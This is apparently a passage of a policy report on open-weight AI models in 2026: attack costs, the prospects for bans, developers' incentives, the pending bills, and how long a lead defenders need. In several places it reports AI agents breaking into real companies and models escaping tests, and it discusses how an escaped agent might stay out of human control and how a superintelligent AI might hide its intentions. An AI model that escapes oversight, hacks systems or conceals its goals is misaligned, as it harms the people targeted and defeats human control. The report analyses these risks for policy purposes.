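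Anthropic disclosed the Mythos 5 incident on July 30. Moonshot later published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found performed about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated networks. This does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is as reckless as Mythos 5, but defenders had only 97 days between the disclosure and the release of an open-weight model with comparable hacking ability.

The clearest warnings may also stop before the danger is greatest. Alexander expects a superintelligent AI to hide its intentions until it is ready to act. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

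The cost of running many copies favours defenders. A long session with Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about $8 through a hosting company, so 700 sessions would cost about $5,500. OpenAI's agents used far more reasoning than a normal session, so a comparable attack would cost more, and a host might notice it. On private hardware, 700 agents would need about 210 H200 chips, at the earlier rate of 54 simultaneous requests per 16 chips, and would cost roughly $10,000 a day. A hobbyist could not sustain that, while a large laboratory could easily run many more agents in defence. But an agent that breaks into other people's servers may not have to pay for its computing power.

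*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, takes the defensive argument furthest. In an exchange that Dickson quotes in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026), he suggests, though he says he is not confident, that by the time an open-weight model becomes dangerous, "an army of superintelligences" could detect and stop its misuse. Dickson answers that such a defence would need something close to global surveillance, and that dangerous abilities are already appearing without the superintelligences that would defend against them.

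An agent doesn't need to match the strongest models to cause harm, because it can choose a badly defended target. The Claude models broke into real companies with basic techniques, and one of them scanned about 9,000 targets before finding a way in. Kimi K3 can attack badly defended targets when given direction and initial access, and it recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Stronger models could help defenders fix these weaknesses, but only on systems whose owners use those models.

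Staying out of human control for long would be harder than a single break-in. An escaped agent based on Kimi K3 would have to copy its very large weights and find enough high-end chips to run them. The owner of those chips could notice the load and switch the machines off. A much smaller model could hide on many more computers, but would be worse at defending its position or recovering from mistakes.

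## Is the spread of frontier-level agents inevitable?

Agents built on today's open-weight models will remain available because nobody can recall the weights. It is less certain that companies will keep releasing each new level of capability within months. That depends on whether the few developers who pay for expensive training keep giving away the results, and whether the American and Chinese governments let them. Either way, small teams are unlikely to keep pace with the frontier.

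Arguments that the spread is inevitable often mix facts about the technology with choices companies have made. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper pointed out that developers had released a powerful new open-weight model every few weeks since DeepSeek's breakthrough that January. Adoption on Hugging Face was growing exponentially, and test scores put the best of these models only a few months behind closed ones. Once released, the models spread quickly and permanently, and nobody can monitor them all. The permanence is a fact about the technology, but the rest results from companies' choices, which they can change.

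### What is already out stays out

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's closed models by nationality, which The Next Web calls the first export-control measure aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic could not practically check nationalities on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. No government could get Kimi K3 switched off this way, because its weights are open.

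Dickson compares the problem to pirated films and images of child abuse. Both remain available after decades of enforcement, despite severe penalties for the abuse images. Restricting who receives a model's weights can also fail. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan within about a week.

But even if a model's files remain available, not everyone can run them. Most people use Kimi K3 through hosting companies, and a government could order the hosts on its territory to stop offering it. Lone developers there would then have to find a foreign host or use a smaller model, while a criminal group with its own servers would keep running Kimi K3. Such an order would do little to stop people from running a 9-billion-parameter agent on a home computer.

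Small teams can also keep improving the open-weight models they already have, within the limits set by the original model. These models will therefore become more dangerous for a while, but they will not keep up with the frontier indefinitely.

### Obstacles to restricting new releases

Dickson, who does not oppose open models in general, thinks people underestimate how hard it would be to restrict them. Rules would have to apply worldwide, because a single permissive country could supply everyone else, and companies could move their work there. Governments would have less than a year after the first warning signs in a closed model to negotiate and enforce those rules. Thieves or insiders might leak closed weights anyway. Stopping people from keeping copies would take harsh penalties and intrusive surveillance, which Dickson considers unrealistic without a global catastrophe to motivate them.

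The surveillance problem is most serious for a ban on possession. A rule about new releases would apply to far fewer organisations, since only a few can pre-train a model near the frontier, and the large data centres they need are hard to hide. Enforcing it would not require searching private computers. The United States and China would still have to agree to the rule, and laboratories would have to guard their weights much better than Meta did in 2023.

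Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, is more pessimistic about bans. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he calls them "impossible to implement". Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with serving one to millions of people, so if the United States banned open models above some level of computing power, another country would eventually train and release them. Americans would then use those models with less oversight than before. This is a good argument that a ban wouldn't stop open models permanently, but a weaker one that it wouldn't delay them, because "eventually" could mean a year or more.

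### Small teams need someone else to pay

A well-funded start-up can afford to retrain a downloaded model but not to train one from scratch. Every project described in the earlier sections started with a larger developer's model, most often one from Alibaba or Moonshot.

It takes only one willing supplier to keep the releases going. Suppose six companies can build a strong open-weight model, and each has a 70% chance of keeping its next one closed. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases its weights is

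1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%.

However, the strongest suppliers of open weights are nearly all Chinese and answer to the same government. If there is a 30% chance that Beijing stops all six at once, the 88% figure falls to 0.7 × 88% ≈ 62%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a shared shock, such as an export rule or a funding crisis, threatens the supply more than any one company's decision to stop.

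If new releases stopped, small teams would fall behind quickly. On Mozilla's estimates, closed models can already handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight ones can, and the length doubles every 5.5 months. After a year without a new starting model, the ratio would be

2^((4.4 + 12)/5.5) ≈ 7.9.

Better post-training would probably recover only part of that, judging by Cognition's gains of about six points over Kimi K3.

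### Why developers open their weights, and why they stop

On November 16, 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and kept the weights closed. This returned Alibaba to its older practice for the Max series after one exception. Qwen3.8-Max, from August, was the first Max model whose weights it had published, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents the closed release as a change from earlier flagships, but the change is smaller than that suggests. Alibaba still plans to open the smaller Qwen4 models.

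Alibaba has an apparent commercial reason to keep Qwen4-Max's weights private, since it sells the model through its own cloud and office products. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) reports that Alibaba also ranks the model above Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests. If the weights were public, any hosting company could sell the same model without having paid to train it. Developers therefore give up more revenue when they release the weights of a better model.

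Moonshot has gone the other way, publishing the weights of Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A less famous company gains more from the attention that open weights attract, and the K3 licence recovers some of the lost income by requiring large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement. Trust is another motive. Uren quotes Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, who said in 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" if people were to use the company's models. His use of "right now" implies that the policy could change once the company has customers.

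American companies have their own reasons to release open weights. Meta's Llama models once dominated open releases, but its recent flagship, Muse Wonder, is closed. Mozilla noted in September that a major US laboratory, which it did not name, had just returned to open weights. Nvidia profits when other people run models, because they need chips. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up whose first open-weight model, Beam, came out in October with 501 billion parameters. A chip maker can afford to support free models for longer than a company that depends on selling access to its models. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report by the European think tank CFG, adds that a developer may give away one product to raise demand for another.

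### Can open models sustain the pace?

Lambert has long championed open models but doesn't expect them to catch up with closed ones. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) wrote in February that the gap was holding steady at about six months and that a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. He was surprised that the gap hadn't widened, because the three leading American laboratories have vastly more resources. He thought open models could take the lead only through a fundamental innovation, such as a way to train models for a hundredth of the cost.

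By mid-2026 he thought the race depended mainly on which developers could afford to keep going. He expected Chinese developers to run into funding trouble first, perhaps before the end of the year. He expected the effect on their models to appear three to nine months later, which would mean between March and September 2027 if the trouble began in December 2026.

Developers of open-weight models show early signs of financial pressure. On August 16, DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3-fold to 4.6-fold, which Mozilla records as the first increase in an open-weight model's list price. Licences became stricter during the year, and Alibaba made its flagship model closed-weight. These changes don't show that money is running out, and demand is strong. In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most text through OpenRouter had open weights. But the developer of a popular model can still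 have trouble funding its work if customers run the model on another company's servers.

Lambert also expects closed laboratories to pull ahead because they can now use reinforcement learning to train on the real work that millions of people do with Claude Code and Codex. Developers who release their weights see much less of what users do. He expects open models to do best at repetitive, automated jobs, which fits the results of Mercor and Noeri on narrow professional tasks.

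This evidence counts against small teams keeping pace with the frontier. They start with a model that is already months old, and distillation rarely makes it better than its teacher model. Small teams can plausibly follow the frontier at a distance as long as the developers who supply their models also do so.

An agent that lags behind the frontier may still be capable enough for misuse. An attacker needs a fixed level of ability to exploit a certain kind of software, whether or not a laboratory has a better model. Defenders, however, can use the better model to prepare.

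### The argument over a ban

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made open weights a political issue in Washington. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the options included sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to the firms on it. Uren was certain that some Chinese companies would be added to the list, and described reports that Beijing was considering export controls on its own open-weight models. Beijing had reason to worry about them, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a released model and use it inside China too.

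On July 24, a group of 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes. By August 2, the letter had 235 signatories, including Amazon, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

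Many of the signatories would lose money from a ban. Nvidia sells the chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, and start-ups build products on free models. Michele Catasta, the head of AI at the coding company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. Their financial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong, and Anthropic, the most prominent company that did not sign, has one too, since it makes its money from closed models.

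Anthropic responded on July 27 with a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, he argued, but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He asked for three other measures:

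- tighter controls on sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China
- action against industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, which would need China's participation to be effective.

The writer Mike Masnick (2026), in the headline of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". He has a point about testing. No published safeguard reliably survives determined retraining, so a fair test of an open-weight model has to measure what it can do without safeguards. A closed model with the same ability could pass because its developer can monitor and block its users. Above some level of capability, identical tests would therefore permit closed releases and prohibit open ones. Amodei does not rule this out, since he wants test results to settle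 whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk.

Washington debated a ban but did not impose one, as Mozilla wrote in September. Zhou found in mid-October that the government had not added any Chinese model developer to the Entity List over distillation. Congress has instead considered limits on what the government itself buys. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on those models. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to avoid models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, and any models derived from those by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

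If that wording became law, it would presumably bar the Pentagon from using SWE-2, which Cognition trained from Kimi K3. Rules like these could push small American teams to build on American models without reducing the number of capable agents worldwide. Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Many lawmakers seem to object more to where open weights come from than to their being open.

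### The case for openness

Some benefits of open weights are hard to get any other way. Much of the safety research in this report required access to the weights. Researchers who could only send requests to a company's service could not have blocked a pattern of activity inside a misaligned model or tested whether filtered knowledge returns after retraining. Casper, who spends most of his time on the risks, finds it hard to overstate how beneficial open models are for safety research and for spreading power and influence more widely.

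Privacy matters to anyone who cannot legally or safely send data to an outside company. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing as legitimate uses of open models. Two of these applied at once in July, when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on its own systems.

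Open weights also help people large companies are unlikely to serve. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. East African farmers diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data.

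Business groups stress the competition argument most. In *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, Dille (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers on December 2 to preserve access because of benefits such as lower costs. Customers who hold the weights can change hosts, keep their own improvements and keep using the model if a supplier raises its prices or shuts down. Anthropic's customers had no such protection in June, when a dispute between the company and the government made two models unavailable.

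The same episode supports a broader argument about power. If a few companies control the world's most useful technology, they can decide who may use it and for what, and a government can pressure all of them at once. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander describes the choice as between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". He thinks people could keep that independence without open weights, but that the ways to do so are fewer and harder. Lambert expects governments to pay for open models because they don't want to rely on one or two foreign companies.

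The July letter's signatories go further and argue that openness makes AI safer. They write that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find weaknesses a single company would miss. They compare this with open-source software, but the comparison is only partly apt. A programmer can often find the cause of a flaw by reading public code and then send every user a fix, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. An attacker who holds an old copy of a model also has no reason to install a safer one. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, particularly in biology.

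Most of these benefits don't require a model near the frontier. Speech recognition, crop diagnosis, private document analysis and much safety research work well with models that are a year or two old. A delay would most reduce defence against advanced attackers and resistance to concentrated power, because a weak model gives little protection against someone with a strong one.

Under CFG's proposal, developers would open a model only when they had credible evidence that they could manage its risks, and researchers could get restricted access to stronger models. Coordination is difficult because, under a voluntary system, each developer decides for itself how dangerous its model is. In 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and placed it behind safeguards. By July, DeepSeek's openly released R1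 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those scores are weak evidence of how much a model could help with weapons, so R1 may not have been as dangerous.

### Bills that could block a release

Three bills in the US Congress would give the government power over dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Power over releases | Who tests the models |
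|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary can block a release that fails safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before each release | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | Government can block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

Congress has passed none of them. A separate Senate draft from September would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

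The power to block a model before release matters much more for open weights than for closed ones, because a developer can still correct a closed model after release. Emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act would be available almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by the current lag, they would match today's closed frontier about a year before the main rules applied.

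The bills' reach is also limited. They target frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending would exclude most small teams. An American regulator could ban American websites and cloud companies from hosting a Chinese model, but could not stop a company in Beijing from publishing one.

Alexander predicts much tougher action after the first disaster. In his view, the public refuses to make even small sacrifices to prepare for a threat, then demands drastic measures once it strikes. He expects criminals to use open weights for hacks that cause billions of dollars in damage, and governments to panic and ban the weights. He therefore thinks safety advocates should state their prediction but not campaign for a ban now, because they would lose and use up influence they need for other causes.

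The events of 2026 partly support this forecast. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act cited recent incidents in which models broke out of tests and hacked other companies when they announced the act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Lawmakers seem to react to incidents, but so far their bills have been about frontier developers in general, probably because the worst cases involved closed models.

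Lambert's view that bans are impossible and Alexander's view that one is coming are compatible. A frightened government can pass a ban quickly, and it would remove open models from most American companies and hosts, but not from criminals or other countries. A ban written in panic could also do more damage to legitimate users than one lawmakers had prepared in advance, which is a reason to work out the details earlier than Alexander suggests.

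### What a delay can buy

Even if every level of capability eventually reaches the public, a delay can make its release much safer by giving defenders time to search for flaws. Selected defenders could do this with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. OpenAI runs a similar early-access project called Daybreak. AI tools probably found the 442 flaws that Linux maintainers disclosed over three days in July.

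Fixes help only once users install them, and the time available for that is

time to install = lead − time before defenders get access − time to find and repair flaws.

Suppose defenders get access after one month and need two more to find and repair the flaws. A four-month lead then leaves one month for installation, and a six-month lead leaves three. If users install fixes at random with an average delay of τ months, the share still exposed after t months is

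e^(−t/τ).

| Average delay in installing fixes | Still exposed with a four-month lead | Still exposed with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 37% | 5% |
| One year | 92% | 78% |

Two extra months of lead almost solve the problem for organisations that update quickly but help slower ones little. Spending on faster updates can therefore be worth more than a longer lead.

Months are enough when defenders get the new ability first, a software update can fix the weakness, and most users install it before attackers have an equivalent model. These conditions must hold for each new generation of models, because each may find flaws the last one missed.

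They don't hold in biology. Amodei argues that capable models might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. A six-month lead is useful there only if governments have already prepared, for instance by screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. Loss of control may be similar, since Alexander thinks the necessary alignment research could take years.

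Governments and companies can try to lengthen the lead. In October, Anthropic introduced defences against distillation, including limits on editing a conversation's history and a system that detects bulk extraction. The company reported that these cut extractable reasoning by 90% to 99%, with some downsides for legitimate users. It wants other American companies to do the same, because otherwise copying will move to less protected services.

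Nobody yet knows how much this will slow the followers. Amodei believes Chinese models come within a few months of the American frontier because of distillation. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, doubts that distillation can explain Kimi K3's performance, and Lambert expects changes in distillation to make little difference. If Amodei is right, the lag should grow noticeably during 2027.

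Chip controls could have a larger effect, because every developer needs computing power for pre-training and reinforcement learning, whatever data it uses. But they are hard to enforce. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed, and Huang said he had not known about it. The controls would also slow the companies that pre-train open-weight models far more than the small teams that download them, so small teams would be affected only with the next generation of weights.
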